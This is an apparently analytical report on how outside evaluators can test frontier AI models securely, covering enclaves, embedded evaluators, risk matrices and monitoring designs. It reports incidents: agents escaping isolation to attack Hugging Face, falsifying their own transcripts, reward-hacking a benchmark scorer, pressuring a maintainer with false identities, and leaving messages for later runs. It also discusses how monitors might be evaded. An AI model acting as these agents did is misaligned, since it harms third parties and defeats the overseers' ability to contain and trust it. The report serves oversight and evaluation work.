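The evaluator can also steer the model. To lower the score to −0.2, the server subtracts 2.8u from the activation, which leaves (1.32, −1.24), and lets the model continue. If the model now behaves worse, its earlier good behaviour may have depended on noticing the test. But the direction might instead represent another difference between the two groups of prompts, such as formal language, so the evaluator should also try it on prompts where that difference doesn't coincide with being a test.

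The server can do all of this and send back only the score and the reply, so the evaluator doesn't need the activations. But the provider can see the prompts and the direction u, so it may work out what the evaluator is looking for.

Fine-tuning can work the same way. The evaluator uploads a few hundred solved hacking exercises, the server trains a copy of the model on them, and the evaluator runs its 500 cyberattack prompts on that copy. A common method leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. For a 10,000 by 10,000 matrix, which has 100 million numbers, a typical adapter might have 320,000. The adapter should stay on the server too, because its shape reveals the width of the layer.

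### Glass-box evaluation

An ICML proposal, *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, aims to hide the evaluator's work from the provider while still giving the evaluator a view of the model's internals. It calls this a "de facto glass-box" evaluation and combines three parts:

- a secure enclave protects the computation;
- a standard "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" gives the evaluator analytical signals, such as the score s, but not the raw weights;
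- a controlled exit, the "governed egress pipeline", limits what leaves the enclave.

For the cyberattack test, the evaluator could send its prompts and the direction u to the enclave, where the provider's model is already loaded. The interface would calculate a score for each token. The exit would check that the output contained only scores in the agreed format and quantity, then release it to the evaluator.

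The proposal describes three ways to set up the system, each distributing trust differently, so that a provider who rejects one might accept another.

Trask and colleagues consider the enclave technology ready for production, but say that someone still has to build and test the evaluation interface. They also say that software to hide a model's internal architecture is future work. Given the attacks on enclaves in 2025 and 2026, calling the enclave technology ready is too generous if the host has a reason to spy on the evaluator.

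Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has built part of a similar design. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes how the think tank ran GLM-5.1, a model of about 744 billion parameters, in an enclave with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs. Pour Demain used vllm-lens, an open-source tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, which attaches small pieces of code called "hooks" to copy out activations as each layer runs. It also demonstrated controls on access to the system.

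The hooks make the enclave's overhead larger. Normally, software records the long series of operations needed for one token and then tells the GPU to replay it with a single instruction. A replay skips the hooks, so the software has to send each operation separately. In confidential mode, all of this extra traffic crosses an encrypted link. McCann-Sayles and Verma give these timings, apparently for a different model:

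| Set-up | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal replay | 0.445 seconds | 0.494 seconds | 11% |
| Separate operations, no hooks | 1.589 seconds | 2.114 seconds | 33% |
| Separate operations with hooks | 1.567 seconds | 2.168 seconds | 38% |

For GLM-5.1, the increase was 6.7% with normal replay and 33.4% with hooks. These percentages don't include the slowdown from giving up replay. In the table, reading internals in confidential mode takes almost five times as long as running the model normally without protection. An evaluator with 500 prompts could accept this delay, and McCann-Sayles and Verma expect that developers could reduce it by switching off replay only for the layers under study.

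The test is good evidence that the method works on a large model. It doesn't show that the method is secure, because GLM-5.1's weights are public and there was no secret to protect. McCann-Sayles and Verma also work for Tinfoil, which makes the enclave platform that Pour Demain used. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a general gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those in place.

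### What an egress limit protects

A limit on how much data can leave protects large secrets well. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up one terabyte. If the evaluator can take away at most 100 megabytes a day, removing all the weights would take

10¹² bytes / 10⁸ bytes per day = 10,000 days,

or about 27 years. The model would be obsolete long before then.

The table compares this with other material. Its figure for activations is an estimate for 500 prompts of 200 tokens each, run on a model with 100 layers that each produce 10,000 two-byte numbers per token.

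| Material | Size | Time or share of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights, one byte each | 1 terabyte | 27 years |
| All the weights, compressed to half a byte each | 500 gigabytes | 14 years |
| All the activations for the 500 prompts | 200 gigabytes | 5.5 years |
| One four-byte score per token | 400 kilobytes | 0.4% of one day's limit |
| A description of the architecture | 4 kilobytes | 0.004% of one day's limit |

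The limit therefore means that the evaluator has to analyse activations on the server, which is only a minor inconvenience if the interface is flexible enough. The limit has to apply to all accounts combined, because 20 accounts that could each take 100 megabytes a day could together remove the weights in 500 days. It also has to cover every way of moving data off the server, including USB sticks and other network connections.

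Any useful limit on how much data the evaluator takes away would still let through an architectural secret that fits in a few kilobytes. To stop such a leak, the provider would have to read the data, which would expose the evaluator's results and perhaps its methods. A size limit avoids this exposure, because a program can count encrypted bytes without reading them. A provider that mainly wants to protect its weights therefore has little reason to insist on reading the evaluator's notes.

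### Secure rooms

Other industries protect small secrets by controlling people and places, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) collects examples. In US patent cases, a company may have to show its source code to the other side. The reviewers read it on the company's secured computers at its lawyers' offices. They can't take copies, and every visit is logged. European Central Bank inspectors get a lockable room in the bank they are inspecting and read-only access to its systems. Visitors to some US intelligence facilities hand over their phones, and cleared staff escort anyone without clearance.

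An AI provider could use similar rules. It could supply the evaluators' computers, keep evaluators away from unrelated teams, and have a lawyer check their notes before they leave. Working on site also avoids sending login credentials to an outside network, where someone might steal them.

These rules don't stop people from remembering what they learn. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators and making them wait before they can join a competitor. In the US, certain senior bank examiners have to wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. With a strong enough restriction, an evaluator might pose less of a risk than an employee who can go straight to a rival. But a waiting period makes it harder for evaluation organizations to hire, because AI companies usually want people with the same skills.

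### From visits to embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator has broader access than a visitor to a secure room. It can work with a provider's systems, staff and documents much as an employee would, usually in the provider's offices. It can therefore examine how the company trains, uses and monitors its models. For example, it can look at earlier versions of a model, the rewards used in its training, and how the company responded to warning signs.

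The first such assessment took place in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR found several previously unknown weaknesses. In one, changing a single setting caused the software to misclassify an agent's traffic, which made it much less likely that anyone would check it. Testers could not have found this flaw by sending secret prompts to an API, and METR called it "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

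In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They could ask staff how OpenAI had put together its data, and requested a fuller set of transcripts when the first had gaps. But they couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

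In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators. On 12 September, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" as well. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

These promises left most of the details open. Charnock and colleagues divide them into seven questions:

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
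|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal AI agents, limits on what the agents can do, model alignment | All three at least |
| How do they gather information? | Through systems, staff and documents | The same access as employees who do similar work, with reasons for any refusal |
| How long do they stay? | For a fixed time, a flexible time or continuously | Continuously |
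| When do assessments happen? | When the provider chooses, at regular intervals, after certain events, or unannounced | Extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree on all of them beforehand |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, a notice, a summary or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
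| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, an oversight body or a government | A senior employee, then the board, and eventually the government |

The AI Evaluator Forum published its minimum conditions on 18 September. It requires independence and wants each company to admit several evaluators with different expertise and let them disclose where they disagree. Evaluators should have the same access as highly privileged employees and be able to speak to staff one-on-one. Companies should not sue or otherwise retaliate against them for unflattering findings, and funding should continue afterward. A company may redact a report only within a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety.

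Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building each assessment around a provider's safety claims, which the evaluator tries to confirm or refute and then reports on publicly. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four such claims: that training didn't reward the model for subverting its developers, that strong tests found no tendency to do so, that the model never tried it during internal use, and that the provider would notice if the model began to reason about doing so. A list of claims makes it easier to decide what access an evaluator needs, but an evaluator who checks only those claims may miss a problem that nobody thought to mention.

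OpenAI published its own priorities for safety assessors in September. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the priorities covered four areas and seven principles, and that OpenAI wanted time to fix problems before evaluators published them.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company as saying it gives assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. These can include source code, training data, earlier versions of models and discussions with researchers.

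| Evaluator | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training records and monitoring systems |
| Goodfire | Models' internals, in order to monitor and debug training | Its own researchers and analysis platform |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Versions of the model from that run, with its training, test and monitoring records |
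| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks on site with a handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts |

METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run, and OpenAI has provisionally agreed to a second assessment of its monitors. Goodfire's work comes closest to the inspection of activations described above, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve their models. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. Contract work can be useful, but the public learns less from it than from an independent report.

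The other arrangements don't give evaluators employee-like access either. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. In MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale complains that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must inform OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation.

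OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees. A company has fair reasons to limit access at first, because an evaluator who could read every message would see much that has nothing to do with safety. But the limits may already be affecting the results. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo's research chief Alex Meinke, OpenAI saw the work as limited to "one part of one model's training". That would not be enough to test a claim about everything a model has done during internal use.

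### Who can withhold findings

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can read it first and request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. If they disagree, Transluce can take the matter to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce's published terms include no time limit on the redaction process, although the AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions require one.

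Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it has access to at least one. This is a serious restriction, because the risks of internal use are one of the main reasons for embedding evaluators. The committee, which has authority over the company, will still receive the complete findings.

Under Apollo's terms, as Mowshowitz quotes them, OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot request them merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo plans two public reports and can explain how any redactions affect them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to describe Apollo's working conditions "meta-transparency".

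Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo might be able to establish this from the system's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, but not that the monitor had been off. However, the rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, and an evaluator with good access to the logs would rarely have to depend on an employee's word.

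These terms are better for evaluators than the ones METR had for GPT-5.6 Sol, when OpenAI had to approve METR's report. Charnock and colleagues would give providers a narrow right to redact sensitive information and have evaluators state which redactions matter to the conclusions. They also mention clauses that would let a provider withdraw before publication. Such a clause might persuade a nervous provider to take part, but it could also let the provider suppress a bad result. At the least, the evaluator should be free to announce that the provider withdrew.

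A confidentiality agreement can't guarantee secrecy. After a data breach at Capital One, a US court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report. Embedded evaluators may also have to give their records to a court, so providers have another reason to limit what evaluators write down.

### The dismissed researchers

Six weeks before the agreements, a dispute at OpenAI showed how hard it is to control what staff tell outsiders. *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (CBS News, 2026) reports the company's claim that the three violated its protocols for handling sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that they worked on safety and had allegedly shared confidential material with an outside AI safety organisation.

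The case for OpenAI is that a provider can't open its systems to evaluators if individual employees decide which secrets to pass on, because it would no longer know what had left the company and would probably give everyone less access. The case for the researchers would be that official channels run through the company under examination, and that safety staff are often the only people who know what an evaluator hasn't seen. Which argument is stronger depends on what the three shared and whether they had first tried to raise it internally. An undisclosed safety problem would be very different from a training method that a competitor could use.

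Whatever the facts, the dismissals may make other employees more cautious with embedded evaluators. Charnock and colleagues expect staff to tell evaluators about some concerns they haven't raised with management, and count this among the ways confidential information could leak. Hearing these concerns is also one of the main benefits of embedding evaluators. A provider could preserve this benefit by letting any employee speak to an evaluator in private, while still holding the evaluator to the agreed rules on publication. OpenAI rules this out by requiring Apollo to report contacts from unapproved staff.

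### When the provider can watch

Embedded evaluation keeps the weights under the provider's controls, but it also lets the provider watch the evaluator's methods as they run. If an evaluator types its 500 cyberattack prompts into one of the provider's laptops, the provider can record them, just as it could if they came through the API. The provider might also get the answer key, the scoring code and the evaluator's notes, which it would not see in an API test.

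Much of an embedded evaluator's work doesn't involve a secret test. For example, METR's review of a training run uses records that OpenAI already has, but OpenAI might learn how METR searches them. If METR searched for transcripts in which a model wrote about hiding something, OpenAI could train its next model to avoid those words, and the same search would find nothing even if the model still hid things.

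A separate, lockable room keeps the provider's employees away from the evaluator's screen, but whoever administers the computer could still see the evaluator's work. Transluce can use some of its own tools and tests at OpenAI, but on devices that OpenAI supplies. One compromise would be a computer that the evaluator owns and sets up but that never leaves the room. It would receive the model's replies over a single connection and score them. Both sides would watch it being wiped at the end, and there would be a size limit on any results taken out. The provider's server would still receive the prompts, but not the answer key or the scoring code.

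The right to publish is another safeguard. It gives the provider more reason not to interfere, although it doesn't hide the evaluator's methods. Transluce will report which access it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. However, an evaluator can only report interference that it notices, and it would see no sign that a provider had quietly copied a set of prompts.

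The most reliable protection is to keep secret tests out of the provider's offices. An evaluator's embedded staff can examine training records, monitoring and internal tests there, while the evaluator runs its secret tests in an enclave on neutral premises. If it has to run them on site, it should treat them as exposed afterwards. For questions like the one METR answered at Anthropic, working on site is worth doing even though the provider can watch, because an evaluator who stayed outside would probably never have found the flaw.

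## Keeping evaluations from weakening security

An embedded evaluator works within the provider's own security controls, but most evaluators connect from outside, and many now test AI agents that can run programs and reach other computers. A system's attack surface is all the points where someone could break into it or misuse it. An evaluation enlarges the attack surface in several ways.

An evaluator's account may give access to an unreleased model with fewer filters than customers get, so attackers have good reason to steal its password. Hurel and colleagues cite an example from elsewhere in the software industry. Google reported in August 2025 that attackers had stolen access tokens from a chatbot that companies had connected to their Salesforce databases, then used the tokens to copy large volumes of customer data. An evaluator's account could give attackers a similar way into a provider's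 systems, especially if nobody closes it when the evaluation ends.

Transcripts are another target. If the evaluator runs its 500 cyberattack prompts on a helpful-only model, the transcripts may contain working attack instructions. The evaluator has to protect every copy, including backups and any files it uploads to an analysis tool. The helpful-only model is also a risk, because anyone who gets into the evaluator's account can ask it for more instructions.

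Agents add a further risk because they can do damage without a human attacker. Evaluators usually run an agent's commands in a sandbox to limit its access to outside systems, as *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains. But a realistic cyberattack test may require the agent to download tools from the internet, and the same connection may let it attack a stranger's computer.

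### RUSI's access–risk matrix

Hurel and colleagues tried to map these risks systematically in a RUSI study published in May 2026. They consulted 39 experts, including evaluators, security specialists and staff of AI companies. Google supported the project, though they state that the study's views are not necessarily Google's.

The study defines seven categories of risk:

- model theft: copying the weights, or distilling the model;
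- capability reconstruction: learning enough about the provider's methods to build a similar model;
- model manipulation: changing the model itself, for example by adding a backdoor;
- jailbreak or safety bypass: getting around the safeguards;
- accidental exposure: leaking something by mistake;
- credential compromise: stealing an evaluator's login details;
- access persistence: using access that should have ended.

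It treats weaponisation, the use of a model to cause real harm, as a possible outcome of the other risks. The matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. "High" means an attack would be much harder without that access, "medium" means the access makes the attack meaningfully easier, and "low" means it contributes only a little.

| What the evaluator can access | High | Medium | Low |
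|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and replies | Jailbreak | Model theft, weaponisation, credential compromise, access persistence | Capability reconstruction, accidental exposure |
| Internals, read only | Model theft, accidental exposure | Capability reconstruction, jailbreak, weaponisation, credential compromise | |
| Internals, with power to change them | Model manipulation, jailbreak, weaponisation, access persistence | Model theft, accidental exposure, credential compromise | |
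| Configuration, such as system prompts | | Jailbreak, accidental exposure, credential compromise, access persistence | Model manipulation |
| Training data | Capability reconstruction, accidental exposure | Model manipulation, weaponisation, credential compromise | Jailbreak |
| Evaluation data and results | Accidental exposure | Capability reconstruction, jailbreak, credential compromise | Model manipulation, weaponisation |
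| Tools and outside connections | Access persistence | Jailbreak | |
| Computing infrastructure | Credential compromise, access persistence | Model theft, model manipulation, weaponisation, accidental exposure | Capability reconstruction, jailbreak |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that the ability to change a model's internals is the riskiest kind of access. They call their ratings indicative and expect to revise them. This caution is justified because the ratings are based partly on expert judgement, and many of the study's examples come from outside third-party evaluation.

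The row for tools and outside connections seems to understate the risk. It has only two ratings and marks weaponisation and credential compromise as not applicable, although another table in the study lists credential compromise as a risk of this access. The study deliberately focuses on what people do. It mentions models that act against their developers' intentions but leaves them out of the ratings. Two months after publication, agents with tools caused the most serious known incidents in AI testing.

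No category in the matrix covers the risk of a provider learning the evaluator's tests. The row on evaluation data comes closest, but it concerns what an evaluator could reveal after seeing a provider's test results and methods. The study omits the risk to the tests because it set out to examine the risks of giving evaluators access. A provider and an evaluator who used the matrix as their only checklist would therefore overlook the need to protect the tests as well as the model.

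### RUSI's controls

The study also lists technical, procedural and contractual controls for most of the risks. The provider is responsible for the technical controls, which include hardware security keys, login details that expire automatically, secure enclaves for access to weights, and environments that block data exports. The provider and the evaluator share responsibility for most of the others. The procedural controls include background screening, security training and a checklist for closing accounts. Contracts can require both sides to report breaches and destroy data after the work, and require the evaluator to let the provider assess its security beforehand.

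The list has no separate entry for model manipulation, even though the matrix lists it as a high risk when someone can change a model's internals. Some controls listed under other risks would help, such as keeping fine-tuning inside a sandbox.

Most of these measures don't threaten the secrecy of a test. An evaluator can use a hardware key and close its accounts on time without showing anyone a prompt. Two of the procedural controls do conflict with secrecy, because a provider that reviews the sessions learns the test. Hurel and colleagues recommend "session logging and review" against model theft and "query pattern review" against capability reconstruction, and they assign the second to the provider alone. Contracts may also require the evaluator to tell the provider about any dangerous capability within a set number of hours. This is easier to reconcile with secrecy, because the evaluator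 can describe the capability without handing over the prompts.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was internally testing several of its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a known weakness in a program and retrieve a piece of data as proof. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

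The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarises OpenAI's early account that the agents broke in to steal the benchmark's solutions. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring program worked. Faults in the benchmark had left many of the agents with impossible tasks. These agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers anyway, but the benchmark's published paper had led them to expect that the scorer would also check whether they had obtained the answers in the intended way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's scorer made no such check.

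METR's account of the motive is more convincing because METR had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. But METR depended on OpenAI for the data and on AI agents for much of the analysis. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where noted. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI published its own findings on the same day. METR had not seen those findings beforehand and did not check them.

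Some agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their task, so telling an agent what is off limits does not reliably contain it. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. An evaluator therefore can't assume a transcript is accurate if the agent could have influenced it.

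### The incidents at AISI and Irregular

Later that month, AISI had an incident in one of its own tests. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated computer networks for agents to attack, in 122 runs with seven models. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the providers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block help with attacks, to measure the models' full capabilities.

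In ten of the runs, agents took actions that AISI had not authorised against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used false identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases people's alertness rather than a technical barrier had prevented it.

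The agents were trying to solve the task. AISI had not told them how they were allowed to use the internet, and in some runs a faulty prompt made them believe that no permitted solution existed. But some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. AISI also admitted that it had accepted the risk of giving earlier models internet access and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

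The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring raised an alert on the morning of 28 July. Staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. OpenAI (2026) reports that AISI told it about the incident on 3 August, six days after the alert.

OpenAI's post also describes a simpler failure at Irregular, a company that tests models' cybersecurity skills. Irregular had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. A fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website, and a model broke into the real one. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the company has fixed the faults and added safeguards, and that a deeper audit is continuing.

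These incidents give providers good reason to ask about an evaluator's security before allowing a test. But the largest of the three took place at OpenAI, so they are not evidence that testing is safer when providers do it themselves.

### Keeping the test from the model

The July incidents show that evaluators have to protect tests from the model as well as from the provider. The model has to read each task, but it doesn't need to know how the evaluator will score its work, what other agents have tried or who is running the test.

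AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. In an experiment published in April, an agent in a sandbox identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

The scoring program and answer key should be on a separate machine that receives the agent's work only after the run ends. In a double-blind test, scoring the replies outside the enclave hides the scoring code from both the model and the provider.

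Once scoring code is public, an agent with internet access can read it, and a later model may learn it in training. For tests of agents, it may therefore be better to have an independent auditor check the code and to publish it only after the test is no longer in use.

Evaluators also need to keep runs separate. One agent in AISI's test left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used them. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol used a credential that another company's agent had left in public. Public messages like those in AISI's test can also expose parts of a secret test to anyone who finds them.

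They also distort the results. If an evaluator runs an agent n times and any two results have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average score is larger than it would be with independent runs by a factor of

1 + (n − 1)ρ.

With 40 runs and a correlation of only 0.1, the factor is 4.9, so the runs give about as much information as eight independent ones. An evaluator that ignores this will be far too confident in the score. Giving each run a fresh machine, new accounts and its own copy of any software service removes the most obvious links between runs.

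Finally, evaluators should check that every task has a solution. Impossible tasks waste runs, and in AISI's and OpenAI's tests they also seem to have pushed agents towards forbidden methods.

### What AISI has changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made the three changes it had promised and could resume most of its testing. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped with the work.

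The first change is tighter control of internet access. AISI promised in its incident report to give its cyber ranges the detailed network controls its other evaluations already had. Staff would also have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. The second change is real-time monitoring that can flag or block actions outside a test's scope. AISI had relied on general security monitoring, which took three days to raise the alarm.

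The third change is to how AISI designs tests. AISI now intends to assume that a capable model may go beyond its task, and to limit in advance what the model could do. It also plans extra checks that the instructions are correct and that an agent can solve the task by the intended route.

AISI describes this as the first phase of the work, and it covers "most" testing, not all. Tests are still hard to keep realistic without the live internet, because evaluators who supply saved web pages and approved tools have to guess what a resourceful attacker would look for. Evaluators also cannot count on newer models to behave better. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software projects in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

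Providers also need to improve how they manage tests. OpenAI said in August that it would review how it identifies risky third-party tests and decides on requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. It also planned to set expectations for isolation, handling login details, monitoring, and when to stop a test. IT Pro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic now automatically blocks a model that tries to leave its test environment or gains internet access, and alerts the people in charge. Anthropic has also moved its high-risk internal cyber tests to better-isolated machines.

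### Why monitoring conflicts with secrecy

A monitor generally has to read a session to recognise misuse, but an evaluator can keep a test secret only by stopping the provider from reading it. Bucknall and colleagues explain why evaluators don't want their tests in a provider's logs, but those logs may be the provider's only way to notice that an evaluator's employee is using the model for a real attack. Zero data retention makes the conflict worse, because it removes the records investigators would need later. AISI's plan to search its past evaluations for similar behaviour depends on having kept the transcripts.

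Some monitoring avoids the conflict. Unusual data transfers triggered the alert that exposed AISI's incident, and a security team can detect such transfers without reading prompts. A firewall can also block every address outside the test network. The provider or the cloud company could operate these controls without learning the test questions, though the addresses and the amount of traffic would reveal something about the task. Network controls should therefore be the first line of defence in any test of agents with tools.

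They would miss prompt 501, the dishonest employee's request for help with an attack on a real hospital, because it travels over the same permitted connection as the other 500. Only someone or something that reads the text can tell the difference. There are four main options:

| Arrangement | Who or what reads the session | Who can stop a run | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator monitors itself | The evaluator | The evaluator, and the provider if the model runs on its API | AISI does this |
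| A monitor inside an enclave sends only alarms | An agreed program | The program, and whoever launched the enclave | Proposal, though OpenAI and Anthropic are building related systems for business customers |
| Sealed logs | Nobody, unless there is an incident | The log itself gives nobody a reason to stop a run in time | Proposal |
| An intermediary | The intermediary | The intermediary, if the parties give it that power | Proposal for proprietary models; ARC Prize does something similar for some open-source entries |

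### Monitoring by the evaluator

The evaluator already knows the test, so letting it do the monitoring reveals nothing new. It is also best placed to judge whether an action is part of the task. For example, a request to break into a server looks alarming to an outsider, but the evaluator knows whether the server belongs to the simulated network.

Self-monitoring can catch a misbehaving model or a single dishonest employee, as long as the people monitoring the test are not the ones running it. At AISI, a separate security team noticed the suspicious traffic. Self-monitoring can't protect the provider from an evaluator whose management is dishonest, and a small nonprofit may struggle to staff it overnight.

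If the model runs on the provider's API, the provider can cut off access at any time, but it may not know that it should. Six days passed before AISI informed OpenAI, which is a good reason for the contract to set a deadline for notification. An evaluator could immediately tell the provider that it had stopped a run for security reasons, then supply the details once it had investigated. The first notice would not need to mention any test content.

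### An alarm from inside an enclave

In a double-blind test, the provider can't see the session, but both sides could agree on a monitoring program and load it into the enclave with everything else. The program would read every prompt and reply but could send the provider only an alarm.

Deciding what should trigger the alarm is difficult. An ordinary misuse filter would flag all 500 cyberattack prompts, because the test is meant to ask for help with attacks. For a fixed list of prompts, the evaluator can publish a cryptographic commitment to the list beforehand, and the monitor can raise the alarm for any prompt that isn't on the list. This would catch an employee who added prompt 501 later, but not an evaluator who included the same prompt in the original list. A trusted auditor would have to read the list to rule that out.

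A commitment doesn't help in tests of agents, because the later prompts depend on what the agent has done. The monitor could instead check whether each command is aimed at a computer in the simulated network. It would still have to make a judgement about some commands, and occasional mistakes would add up. If the monitor wrongly objected to 1% of harmless items, a run with 500 of them would have only a 0.7% chance of finishing without a false alarm:

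0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007

To limit false alarms to one honest run in 20, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one item in 10,000.

Like results and running times, alarms can leak information about the test, so the monitor should send at most one per run. An urgent alarm can't be held until a release time fixed in advance, as results can, so its timing will still reveal a little. A provider that wrote the monitor could exploit this by making it raise an alarm when a particular topic appears. The evaluator must therefore be able to inspect the monitor's rules, although a dishonest evaluator could then use them to avoid detection.

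The program should be able to stop the run itself, because a person who receives an alarm without details can't easily judge how serious it is. The party that launched the enclave can also switch it off, but doing so destroys the key to the enclave's memory, and the evidence is lost unless the enclave has already saved a record elsewhere.

### Sealed logs

A sealed log would provide that record. The enclave would encrypt the whole session and store it where nobody could read it unless something went wrong. The evaluator has its own copy of the replies, but it could delete prompt 501 before showing that copy to anyone. A log that the enclave writes and signs would prevent this.

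Neither side should be able to open the log alone. One solution is to divide the key among the provider, the evaluator and an independent custodian so that any two of them can recover it. In a toy version, the key is 42 and all arithmetic uses remainders after division by 101. The enclave picks a random number, say 17, and calculates

f(x) = 42 + 17x.

It gives the provider f(1) = 59, the evaluator f(2) = 76 and the custodian f(3) = 93, then deletes the key. One share reveals nothing about the key, because every possible key has a suitable line through that point. Any two shares determine the line. The provider and the custodian, for example, can combine theirs to find the slope, (93 − 59) / 2 = 17, and then the key, 59 − 17 = 42. An investigation can therefore go ahead even if the evaluator refuses to cooperate, but the provider can't read the test on its own.

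The contract has to define what counts as an incident, such as a complaint from a victim or an alert about network traffic. It should also limit how much the provider sees. AISI had to examine all 122 runs to find the ten with unauthorised actions. If the provider had opened every log, it would have learned the entire test. Instead, the custodian could read all the logs and pass on only the relevant runs. The evaluator would then replace the exposed material. A separate key for each run makes this partial disclosure possible.

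The tested agent must also have no access to the records, given the falsified transcripts that METR found. Even then, a sealed log can deter people and help investigators afterwards, but it can't interrupt an attack, and the prospect of later review may not deter an agent. Tests of agents with tools therefore need live monitoring as well as a sealed log.

### An intermediary with the power to stop

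A human intermediary can distinguish a test from a real attack better than a simple program can, because a person can read the session live and ask questions when something looks suspicious. The neutral intermediary that Bucknall and colleagues suggested could do this, stop a run, and tell the provider only what it needed to know.

The contract and the technical set-up both have to support that power. If the intermediary can only advise, an evaluator close to an important result may be tempted to continue. But if the intermediary can stop a run for any reason, a provider may press it to interrupt a test that is going badly. A reasonable compromise is to let the intermediary pause a run immediately but require it to give both sides, within a day, a written reason that reveals no test content.

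People can't keep up with a thousand agents working at once, so an intermediary would need automated monitors for large tests. The intermediary would mostly review the monitors' alarms, so the monitors' errors would still matter. For a test of 500 prompts without tools, one person could read and approve the whole list in advance, and a program could then make sure that the evaluator sent nothing else.

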